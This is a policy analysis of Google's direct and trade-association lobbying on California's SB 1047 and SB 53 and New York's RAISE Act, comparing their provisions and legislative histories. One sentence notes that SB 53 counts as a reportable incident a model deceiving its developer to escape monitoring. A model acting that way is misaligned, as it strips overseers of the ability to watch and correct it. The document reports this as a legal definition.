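# Google's lobbying on state frontier AI bills, from California's SB 1047 to New York's RAISE Act

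## The three bills and how a company can influence them

Between 2024 and 2026, the legislatures of California and New York passed three bills to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. A narrower successor, SB 53, became law a year later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it, and she signed the rewritten version in March 2026.

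Google trains the Gemini models and has revenues far above any threshold in these bills, so each bill was written for companies like it. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the developers that mobilised against SB 1047. Google's part in the two later bills is much harder to establish, partly because of how California and New York make law and how little of the bargaining outsiders can see.

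### Frontier models and catastrophic harm

"Frontier model" began as a loose industry term for the most advanced models of the time, and legislators had to define it precisely enough for a court to apply. All three bills start with the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act generally also required that the computing power used cost more than $100 million. A developer can work out these figures before training starts, and a start-up with a small model doesn't have to think about them. However, computing power is only a proxy for danger.

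Most state AI laws deal with harm from the use of a system, such as discrimination or deepfakes. Kohler points out that SB 1047 was unusual in regulating the development process itself. It did so because its supporters feared harms for which a lawsuit afterwards is a poor remedy, such as a model helping someone to kill thousands of people. The bill's findings mention biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks.

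Supporters also doubted that companies would police themselves. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, begins with an open letter from current and former AI company employees, who warned that their employers had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The committee's staff thought the bill's demands were modest because the risk assessments resembled procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

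Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose objections to the bill Kohler summarises, wanted legislators to deal with demonstrable problems such as misinformation and job losses before hypothetical ones. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that other bills covered many of the demonstrable problems. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) criticised the bill's threshold, arguing that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones, so a law aimed only at size could give the public a false sense of security. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. Yet he accepted that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, which left room for a second attempt.

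Newsom then convened a group of academics and other experts, who reported in June 2025. SB 53 took up their recommendations and relied mainly on disclosure. According to its findings, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them report consistently or in enough detail.

### What each bill required

The table describes the bills as the two legislatures passed them. Its sources are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and, for the original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

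| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act, original (passed June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or made by fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million; operators of large computing clusters | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing power for such models; universities exempt for academic research |
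| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks or autonomous conduct; comparably grave harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage |
| Testing and safety framework | Written protocol before training; risk assessment before release; reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it; a transparency report accompanies each new model | Written protocol with detailed testing procedures before release; test records that outsiders could replicate |
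| Limits on release | No release or commercial use at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | None | None |
| Third-party audit | Every year from 2026 | None; the framework describes how the developer uses outside assessors | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are at imminent risk | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division |
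| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who work on safety risks | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% for repeat violations; also damages and court orders | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations; also court orders |
| Enforcer | California attorney general | California attorney general | New York attorney general |

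Under SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, an attorney general could argue in court that a model was too dangerous to release, whatever the developer's own documents concluded. SB 53 does not give the state that argument. It requires a large developer to explain in a framework how it approaches ten listed topics, from cybersecurity to internal use of its models, and then to do what it wrote. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty before anyone gets hurt, but the statute sets no standard for how good the framework has to be.

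The bills also differ in which incidents a developer must report. Suppose a hacker copies a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, but has not yet used them. Under SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, the developer would have had to report the theft within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, the theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 53 does cover one kind of warning sign without any injury, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

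SB 1047's maximum civil penalties would have risen with the cost of the compute used to train a model. At the bill's $100 million threshold, the ceilings would have been $10 million and $30 million, the same as the flat sums in the original RAISE Act. For a model with $1 billion of training compute, they would have been $100 million and $300 million. However, SB 1047 reserved these penalties for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations, the attorney general could still have asked a court for an order.

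SB 1047 would probably have covered Google both as a developer of AI models and as a company that rents out computing power. The bill required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' resources. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no equivalent requirements for cluster operators.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's guide, incorrectly says the original RAISE Act had an annual third-party audit and a section protecting employees. The text that passed, S6953-B, contains neither, so lobbying during the negotiations after passage could not have removed them. They may come from an earlier print of the bill.

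### Timeline, February 2024 to March 2026

Most of the California dates come from two entries in the bill tracker FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* and *Artificial intelligence models*. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in the AI law database AGORA, gives the start and end dates of the New York bill's first passage.

- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
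- 21 May 2024: The California Senate passes it.
- 28 August 2024: The Assembly passes an amended version, and the Senate accepts it the next day.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 7 January 2025: Wiener introduces SB 53.
- 5 March 2025: The RAISE Act enters the New York Assembly, where Alex Bores sponsors it. Senator Andrew Gounardes's matching bill follows on 27 March.
- 28 May 2025: The California Senate passes SB 53, 37 to 0.
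- 12 June 2025: Both New York chambers have now passed the RAISE Act.
- 5 September 2025: Assembly amendments give SB 53 its final form.
- 12 September 2025: The Assembly passes SB 53. The Senate accepts the changes a day later by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026.
- 19 December 2025: Hochul signs the RAISE Act, a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted.
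- 8 January 2026: The New York sponsors put forward the agreed rewrite.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the amended RAISE Act, with an effective date of 1 January 2027.

### Points of influence in Sacramento

A California bill goes through policy committees, a fiscal committee and a floor vote in each chamber before it reaches the governor. Companies and trade associations usually first state their position formally in a letter. The standard positions are "support", "support if amended", "concerns", "oppose unless amended" and "oppose". An "oppose unless amended" letter is in effect an offer, since it names the changes that would end the opposition. Committee staff read the letters and use them in the analysis that members receive before voting.

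The published list of supporters and opponents can leave out much of this activity. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026) instructs staff to count "oppose unless amended" as opposition but to leave "support if amended" and other conditional positions off the list. The letters still go into the bill file. A company could therefore submit a long letter of concerns that every member's staff reads and still not appear on the list. The policy covers only one committee and dates from after SB 53 became law, so it does not establish how other committees treated the earlier bills. It is still a good reason not to treat a company's absence from a list as proof that it stayed out.

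Witnesses get very little time at hearings. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) records an April 2024 session at which the presiding member allowed two witnesses a side, with two minutes each. Everyone else could give only a name, an affiliation and a position. Another chair said, in a transcript from CalMatters, that every committee used the same rules. Four minutes is hardly enough to argue over the definition of a safety incident, so companies have to make detailed requests by letter or in private meetings. The limit also favours trade associations, since one witness can speak for many companies.

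Bills that would cost the state more than a set amount then go to the Appropriations committee's suspense file. Members decide on the whole file at one quick hearing, without testimony, and may hold a bill there or release it with amendments. SB 1047 went onto the Senate's file on 6 May 2024, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*, and came up for decision ten days later. This process gives opponents an opportunity, because a bill can die without a recorded argument about its merits. Formal positions are also harder to follow at this stage, because the California Senate Appropriations Committee keeps the letters it receives but doesn't list supporters or opponents in its analyses.

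The most consequential edits come in the last weeks of a session. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* shows new versions of SB 1047 on 19 and 22 August 2024, the second six days before the Assembly vote. SB 53 reached its final form a week before its Assembly vote. In its analysis *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposed, and three other business groups as opposed unless amended. It also warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The listed positions may therefore apply to an earlier draft.

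A California governor can sign or veto a bill that has passed but cannot rewrite it, so anyone who wants the governor's help in changing the wording has to get it before passage. The governor's staff took part at that stage with SB 53. Wiener thanks Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation" in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The final window to influence SB 1047 was short, since Newsom vetoed the bill twenty days after it reached his desk on 9 September 2024.

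### How Albany differs

Lobbyists in New York have much longer to influence a bill after the vote. The legislature does not have to send a bill to the governor immediately, and the governor can decide as late as the end of the calendar year. Legislators passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025 but did not deliver it to Hochul until December, so its contents could still change for six months after it passed (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*).

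The RAISE Act's terms remained open after the legislature passed it because New York allows chapter amendments. A governor who dislikes part of a bill can offer to sign it if the sponsors agree to changes. Once they settle the terms, the governor signs the original text, and the legislature passes a second bill in the new year to enact the agreed changes. A sponsor who refuses to negotiate risks a veto, which gives the governor most of the leverage.

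Hochul first proposed replacing the whole text of the RAISE Act with language close to SB 53. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes a stalemate, after which legislative leaders won back some stricter terms. In her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield quote, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement to make "certain clarifications". These were made through a second bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one.

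Ordinary advocacy had limited influence under this procedure. The San Francisco Public Press (2026) counted 79 letters to New York legislators about the RAISE Act, 73 of them in favour, but those letters helped a bill that was going to pass anyway. Shaping the final wording required access to the governor's office in the autumn, when there was no committee hearing to attend or list of positions to join.

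### What the public can see

Position letters are public records under California's Legislative Open Records Act, but the legislature does not post them online, CalMatters (2026) reported. Lawmakers and their staff can read every letter in the electronic portal, while the public has to ask legislative staff for them one bill at a time. Two Assembly members introduced bills in 2026 to post the letters online, but both bills failed, KPBS's *What are they trying to hide?* (2026) reports. One of the two members was Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the Assembly privacy committee when it analysed SB 1047 and SB 53.

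The same act also exempts lawmakers' own correspondence, which is a larger gap. Anyone can request a letter filed with a committee, but an email to a senator's office proposing new wording may never become public. The San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener for documents about his contacts with industry while he was revising SB 53 in late summer 2025. Wiener did not respond, and legislative officials declined to release anything. A researcher can compare two drafts to see which words changed and still be unable to learn who asked for the change.

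New York publishes the governor's approval message and the text of the chapter amendment, but not the details of the negotiation that led to them. Hochul's first proposal became public through press reports and the sponsors' comments.

Both states also require regular lobbying reports. In California, companies that employ lobbyists file every quarter, listing the bills they tried to influence and the total they paid. In New York, lobbyists file every two months and their clients twice a year, listing bill numbers and the officials or offices they contacted. Neither state requires companies to disclose which side they took or how much they spent on a particular bill. A filing that names SB 53 or the RAISE Act is good evidence that a company lobbied on the bill, but it doesn't show what the company wanted.

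## What Google itself wrote and said

Google's own statements are easiest to find on SB 1047. It wrote to legislators about the bill and registered a formal position. Most of what commentators attribute to Google on SB 53 and the RAISE Act came from groups it belongs to.

### The 2024 letter on SB 1047

Google told California legislators in a letter that SB 1047 would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". The Markup's August 2024 article *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* quotes that line and also reports similar warnings from Meta and more than 130 start-up founders. The article came out just before the Assembly's suspense-file hearing on 15 August, so Google must have sent the letter before that date. Several web searches turned up neither the letter's full text nor its exact date, and The Markup does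 not list the amendments Google asked for. Anyone can request the letter from the legislature.

Google presumably asked for amendments. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a LessWrong forum post surveying company positions, lists its registered position as "oppose unless amended". Meta registered only "concerns" and Anthropic "support if amended", so Google's registered position was the most hostile to the bill of the three.

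In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, an article for The Nation, Lovely (2024) called Google's and Meta's opposition unusually strong. Other companies asked for a weaker bill or let trade associations speak for them. Lovely plainly favours the bill, but the observation seems fair, since Google signed its own letter even though TechNet, an association it belongs to, was already opposing SB 1047.

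The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) comes closest to summarizing Google's case. It is part of a comparison of AI companies by the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules. It says Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, opposed the bill on the grounds that its safety rules would burden developers and stifle innovation, and that oversight by individual states could fragment regulation. The summary is too short to show which provisions Google objected to most.

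### How the objections compare with the bill's wording

The warning about "least favorable jurisdictions" is rather weak as a comparison of California with other places, because SB 1047 applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever its offices were. A company that moved its researchers to Texas would have had the same duties. To escape them, it would have had to stop doing business in what Lovely describes as the world's fifth-largest economy. The bill therefore gave Google little reason to train its models elsewhere, though Google may have had good reasons to dislike it.

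Wiener replied that California had heard this before. Speaking at the start-up incubator Y Combinator, he recalled that many people in the technology industry had opposed the state's 2018 privacy law and predicted that everyone would leave. They stayed, and in his view the law set a strong standard. The precedent is limited because a privacy law changes how a company handles data, whereas SB 1047 would have let the state go to court over whether a company could release its main product.

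The complaint about burden deserves more credit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered it in its analysis of 18 June 2024 by pointing to the $100 million threshold, which excluded small developers. That addresses a start-up founder's concern but not Google's, since Google trains the kind of model the bill was about. The committee also answered that developers already claimed to do similar risk assessments. This does apply to Google, since the major AI companies had made voluntary testing and safety commitments to the White House and at international meetings.

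However, the risk assessments were only part of the package. Under the version before the committee in June, a developer would also have had to:

- certify its compliance every year to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, which could charge fees for the filing;
- obtain a certificate from an auditor accredited by that division before using or releasing a model, starting in 2028;
- publish a uniform price schedule for commercial access to its models.

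The attorney general could have sought an order to delete a model and its weights, but only where there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was a share of the model's full development cost excluding labour, whereas the final bill counted only the cost of computing. In some circumstances, courts could have disregarded the legal separation between affiliated companies, for example where a company had arranged its subsidiaries to avoid liability. The staff's description of "basic risk assessments" understates these provisions, though they are not obviously unreasonable for a company of Google's size.

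Google would have had further duties as a seller of computing power. The June version defined a computing cluster as a set of connected machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to perform the 10^26 operations that defined a covered model. Its operator would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, record their business purpose, assess whether they intended to train one, and keep the records, including the customers' IP addresses, for seven years. It would also have had to publish a price schedule for its computing services. A laboratory that rents all its computing power would have had only the duties the bill placed on developers.

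It was also unclear what the law would count as safe enough. Developers had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and had to identify tests sufficient to provide that assurance. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that developers would have to certify their models could never cause harm. Lovely showed that this was wrong, because the bill defined reasonable assurance as less than "full certainty or practical certainty". Google's quoted words do not include the firm's exaggeration. But a developer could accept the bill's definition and still not know which tests would persuade a court. Google was not alone in wanting changes, since the committee thought the bill's terminology and enforcement provisions needed more work.

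Wiener argued for binding rules because he considered promises too weak. He told legislators that "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years", or what pressure for profit they will be under. This is a strong argument against relying on voluntary commitments, but it does not settle whether SB 1047 was the right way to enforce them. Google's position of "oppose unless amended" is at least compatible with accepting some enforceable version.

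Wiener agreed with part of Google's argument about fragmentation. He told Lovely that he would prefer one strong federal law, but that Congress had not meaningfully regulated technology in decades, apart from its action against TikTok. He added that the Republican Party had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. The forecast of conflicting state laws came partly true within a year of Google's letter, when New York's legislature passed a bill with different reporting deadlines and a different definition of who was covered. New York later rewrote the bill on California's model, which narrowed the differences and suggests that states can limit the problem themselves, though late.

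### Whistleblowers

Google, Meta and Microsoft all sent legislators long letters that contained little about whistleblower protection, according to The Markup. Google declined the publication's request for comment.

The provision would have filled a gap in existing law, which mainly protects employees who report that their employer has broken a law. An engineer who sees a company release a dangerous model may have nothing illegal to report. SB 1047 would have let that engineer go to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, and barred the employer from blocking the disclosure. Legislators strengthened these protections after current and former employees of OpenAI and Google asked for such safeguards in an open letter in June 2024. Google employees had also spoken out in 2021, after the co-leads of the company's Ethical AI team lost their jobs.

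Google may have stayed silent on the protections because it had no objection to them, because it wrote before legislators expanded them, or because it saw no advantage in arguing publicly against its own employees' right to report danger. Its silence doesn't show that it supported the protections, but there is also no sign that it tried to remove them from the bill.

### After the August amendments

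On 15 August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that addressed some of the industry's criticisms. They abolished the proposed Frontier Model Division, removed the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". But the final bill was stricter than the June version on audits, requiring them yearly from 2026 instead of 2028.

A company with a conditional position could now say whether the legislature had met its conditions, as Anthropic did in a letter to Newsom. Searches for a similar letter from Google returned only requests from associations. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) lists eight organisations that signed a request on 28 August, and Google is not among them. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce argued in its *Request for Veto* (2024) that no amendment could have fixed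 the bill.

Google probably remained opposed. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* records that Anthropic became neutral on the final version and notes no such shift by Google. The evidence supports the claim that Google never withdrew its objection, but not that it asked the governor for a veto.

### The employees who disagreed

On 9 September 2024, with SB 1047 on Newsom's desk, around 120 current and former employees of AI companies published a statement supporting the bill, which Google opposed. The signatories came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had worked at Google Brain, and Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI.

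The signatories wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also considered it "feasible and appropriate for frontier AI companies to test" for such dangers and to adopt reasonable safeguards. Their view is directly relevant to the argument about burden because some of them had worked at the companies that would have to do the testing.

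The statement is weaker evidence of what people at Google thought. Axios does not break down the signers by employer or separate current staff from former staff, and 120 people are a tiny share of these companies' workforces. People who worry about catastrophic risk were also more likely to sign. The statement shows that some people with technical knowledge of frontier models disagreed with Google, but not that most of Google's researchers did.

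### SB 53 and Wiener's letters of July 2025

In July 2025, Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI, among others, asking for their views on SB 53 in an attempt to avoid a repeat of the 2024 fight. Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025), a newsletter about the law's passage, quotes his office's aim of a bill that "enhances transparency while fostering the innovation that drives California's economy". The bill was not final until September, so the companies had a chance to influence the text.

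The newsletter does not describe a response from Google. It says most industry executives stayed neutral and did not publicly oppose the bill, while Anthropic endorsed it. "Neutral" is a broad label here, since *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* lists OpenAI as an opponent that wrote a letter against SB 53, and quotes Meta calling the bill a step in the right direction after it passed. The survey gives a position for Google on SB 1047 but not on SB 53.

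Legislative staff also did not mention Google in their short accounts of supporters and opponents. In an early analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named advocacy groups on one side and business associations on the other. By the committee's later analysis, Anthropic had joined the supporters. These accounts are selective, though. The introduction to the committee's June 2024 analysis of SB 1047 named three trade associations as opponents but not Google, which registered its opposition to that bill at some point in 2024.

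In a September 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, Senator Scott Wiener's office credited Google and three other developers with voluntary commitments to test their models and establish safety protocols. The office presented SB 53 as a way to write those commitments into law and hold competitors to the same standard. The release quotes nobody speaking for Google, but it does quote Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur whose start-up Writely became Google Docs and who was urging Newsom to sign.

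The simplest explanation for Google's quieter response to SB 53 seems to be that it had less reason to fight than in 2024. The bill was much narrower than SB 1047, its maximum penalty was trivial for Google, and Google may already have been doing most of what the bill required. Google may also have left the lobbying to its associations or made its case in private.

The last possibility is plausible. In the same year, Google organised opposition to a California privacy bill without taking a public position on it, as The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) revealed. The tactics were legal, but California Common Cause, a group that campaigns for open government, criticised them. The episode did not concern SB 53, and it would be unfair to assume that Google did the same with that bill. But it shows that Google's public silence on a California bill does not necessarily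 mean indifference.

### The RAISE Act

There is even less evidence on New York. The Future of Life Institute has an entry on the RAISE Act under Google DeepMind, but it describes the opposition of an industry group "with ties to Google", which argued that the bill could conflict with federal policy and put overly broad restrictions on AI development. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* names two associations that represent Google and opposed the bill, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Tech:NYC, but attributes no statement to Google itself.

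These may not be Google's views, because both associations also represent Amazon and Meta, and an association's position need not match that of every member. A reader who skims the institute's comparison could miss this and conclude that Google itself had opposed the bill. Google's membership is a reason to suspect that it had no strong objection to the associations' campaign, but it doesn't show whether Google wanted the bill defeated or only changed, or how much it cared.

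The two comparisons came out in September and November 2025, before Hochul signed the act and legislators replaced its text, so they don't show what Google thought of the amended version.

### Google's principles and its preference for federal law

Google's view of AI regulation helps explain its reaction to SB 1047. The Future of Life Institute reports that during debate on the European Union's AI Act, Google opposed classifying general-purpose models as "high-risk" and argued that regulation should target downstream applications. On this view, strict rules should apply when a hospital uses a general-purpose model for diagnosis, but the company that trained it should not face them merely because the model is powerful.

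All three American bills instead start with the developer, before anyone knows what customers will do with a model. Google's approach works well for hospitals and banks, where a regulator can find the organisation using the system and hold it responsible. It works much less well for the harms these bills target, because someone trying to build a biological weapon will not comply with rules for downstream users. That leaves the developer as the obvious party to regulate.

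Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 didn't account for high-risk settings resembles an argument Google made in Europe. Other critics of the bill had also asked for rules aimed at particular uses, so the resemblance isn't evidence that Google persuaded him.

Google's preference for federal law became more prominent in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025), Google responded to the Trump administration's request for comments on an AI Action Plan by asking for federal leadership on copyright, export controls and development standards, and warned that state rules could hinder innovation. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that by August, Google was among the companies pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Google also backed a proposed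 federal moratorium on state AI laws and favoured preemption together with a light-touch federal framework, according to *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*. Depending on its wording, such a law could have overridden both SB 53 and the RAISE Act without Google having to oppose either by name.

A company can prefer federal rules and still support a state bill. Anthropic said that the federal government was best placed to regulate frontier AI and that a patchwork of state laws was undesirable, but it endorsed SB 53 because it did not want to wait for Congress. We therefore can't infer from Google's stated preference what it would have told Wiener about his bill.

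## Letters and testimony from trade associations

Trade associations wrote far more about these bills than Google did, and their lobbyists gave most of the industry's testimony at the hearings in Sacramento. Their letters contain detailed objections that are missing from Google's few public statements. It is harder to tell whether Google shared those objections.

### The groups and their ties to Google

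The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led the coalition that fought SB 1047. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) signed the coalition's letters of March, May and September 2024. Google belongs to TechNet, and both CCIA and the New York group Tech:NYC represent it. Chamber of Progress and NetChoice are also widely known to have Google's backing, though their letters on SB 1047 don't name their corporate supporters. The letters don't name the member companies of CalChamber or the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, so they don't show whether Google belongs to either group.

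Sources conflict on whether Google belongs to the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development. The Alliance is not among the named signers of any of these letters, and its views are poor evidence of Google's views.

The table combines the letters, the hearing transcripts and the California committee's September 2025 list of positions. The New York positions come from the LessWrong survey of company lobbying.

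| Group | Tie to Google | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalChamber | Not established | Oppose | Oppose unless amended | Not established |
| TechNet | Google is a member | Oppose | Oppose unless amended | Not established |
| CCIA | Represents Google | Oppose | Oppose unless amended | Oppose |
| Chamber of Progress | Widely known backer | Oppose | Oppose | Not established |
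| NetChoice | Widely known backer | Oppose | Not on the committee's list | Not established |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Not established | Oppose | Oppose | Not established |
| Tech:NYC | Represents Google | Not established | Not on the committee's list | Oppose |

California's committee staff list supporters and opponents in their bill analyses, but New York has no close equivalent, so a gap in the last column doesn't mean that the group was inactive in New York.

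### The letters against SB 1047

CCIA (2024) and seven other organisations sent the first coalition letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 26 March 2024. Ten groups signed the next one on 8 May, including the software industry association SIIA (2024) and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which had not signed in March. Shortly before the August floor vote, CalChamber sent Assembly members a "floor alert", a short note urging them to vote no. On 6 September, fourteen groups asked Newsom to veto the bill.

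CalChamber reused long passages from one letter to the next while Wiener kept changing the bill, so some of its objections were much stronger in March than in September.

### Proving safety before training

The March 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required a developer to consider, before training a model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". The developer could do so only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as making a biological weapon much easier to build. It would also have had to account for later modifications, including those by outside experts deliberately trying to bring out dangerous abilities.

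CCIA and its co-signers called the rule a catch-22, because a developer would have to train a model to learn whether it was safe, but could not train it before knowing. They concluded that the bill would stop developers from training frontier models. Chamber of Progress (2024) had made much the same argument two weeks earlier, adding that the rule would force companies to guess every way later users might misuse a model before knowing what it could do.

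The coalition was right about the testing problem but overstated the consequence, as its next letter inadvertently shows. By the end of April, Wiener had replaced the determination with an optional "limited duty exemption". SIIA and the other signers called this "a distinction without a difference", because a developer without the exemption would have the same duties as one that had been unable to make the old determination. But that means the earlier version also allowed a developer to train a model without proving safety in advance, as long as it accepted those duties, which were a real burden and included being able to shut the model down.

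The Assembly privacy committee removed the exemption in June. Ronak Daylami, who lobbied on the bill for the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), told the committee that its amendments were the most substantial so far and made the bill's structure more straightforward, according to CalMatters' transcript. She still objected that developers had to build in a full shutdown before training, even for harmless uses of a model. The final bill required the risk assessment before release. In its *Floor Alert*, CalChamber acknowledged that the amendments had touched on the timing of training but said most of its core concerns remained.

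Testing a finished model looked feasible, at least for 2024 models. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and takes no position on legislation, told the privacy committee that the safety tests took a matter of weeks. He estimated that they cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, or a single-digit percentage of the cost of a $100 million training run.

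Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought legislation was premature. At the July hearing recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), he said the bill applied hypothetical tests to hypothetical risks. He wanted public funding for research into better benchmarks, and expected market and peer pressure to make companies use them. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation co-sponsored the bill, replied that companies' voluntary efforts were unreliable and said Meta and Microsoft had disbanded responsible AI teams. Stoica was probably right that the science of testing was immature, but his alternative would let a company release a model even after an alarming test result.

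### Liability for other people's misuse

The associations' most persistent objection was that SB 1047 would punish developers for what other people did with their models. They wanted liability to rest with the user who meant to do harm. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) told the judiciary committee that the bill was like requiring the maker of a powerful engine to certify that nobody could ever build a dangerous vehicle with it, and then holding the maker responsible for the vehicle. CalChamber's veto request (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024) added a more specific case, in which someone trains an existing model further on weapons data that its original developer had left out. CalChamber thought it unfair to ask the developer for guarantees about what such a person might do years or decades later.

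Wiener answered that the bill required no guarantee. It required developers to assess the risk of catastrophic harm and take reasonable steps to reduce it, and only the attorney general could enforce the law. He also accepted the comparison with engines, but argued that governments make manufacturers follow safety rules when they design planes, even though a pilot who deliberately crashes a plane is responsible for the crash.

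That is a good reply, but Wiener's other argument, that the bill's liability was much narrower than existing law, is less convincing. People could already sue a developer under ordinary tort law for harm of any size, and when Assemblymember Joe Patterson asked whether SB 1047 would stop such lawsuits, Wiener said it would not. The bill would therefore have added to developers' existing legal risk. Wiener also told the privacy committee that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, although the bill allowed action against imminent threats too.

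He did narrow the developer's responsibility for modified models. By July, the bill treated a model that had undergone extensive fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, as a new model for which the original developer was not responsible. The final bill set the threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. CalChamber's claim in the floor alert that developers would be liable for harm from any model built on theirs was therefore wrong for the most expensive modifications. The claim was stronger for cheaper ones, and the person in CalChamber's weapons example might need to spend far less than $10 million.

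After the August amendments made "reasonable care" the standard, CalChamber asked whether a developer could ever reasonably release a model if it could not rule out a catastrophe. Under ordinary negligence law it could, because courts ask what precautions a careful person would take and don't require eliminating all risk. However, no court had applied that standard to a frontier model, so companies could reasonably worry about which precautions a judge would consider sufficient.

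### Open models

The associations argued that SB 1047 was incompatible with releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, because a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. CCIA and its co-signers made the same argument about incident reports, which they thought would require developers to monitor every later use of their models.

Stoica warned the judiciary committee that the bill would discourage Californian developers from releasing open models, and predicted that within a year everyone would be using foreign ones, probably Chinese. Three of the six best open models in his laboratory's ranking were already Chinese. He also expected doctoral students to take their research elsewhere. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody could test these predictions.

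By then Wiener had amended the bill so that the shutdown duty covered only models still in the developer's possession. He told the committee that he had always intended this and that the open-source community had asked for the clarification. He also said that Meta, the largest developer of open models he knew of, had publicly committed to safety testing.

The amendment addressed the complaint about shutdown but not the one about liability. A company that has published a model's weights has more reason to fear a duty of care than one that sells access through its own servers, because it has lost most of its ability to block dangerous users or improve safeguards after release. This concern mattered more to Meta than to Google, whose Gemini models are closed.

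### Regulating development instead of use

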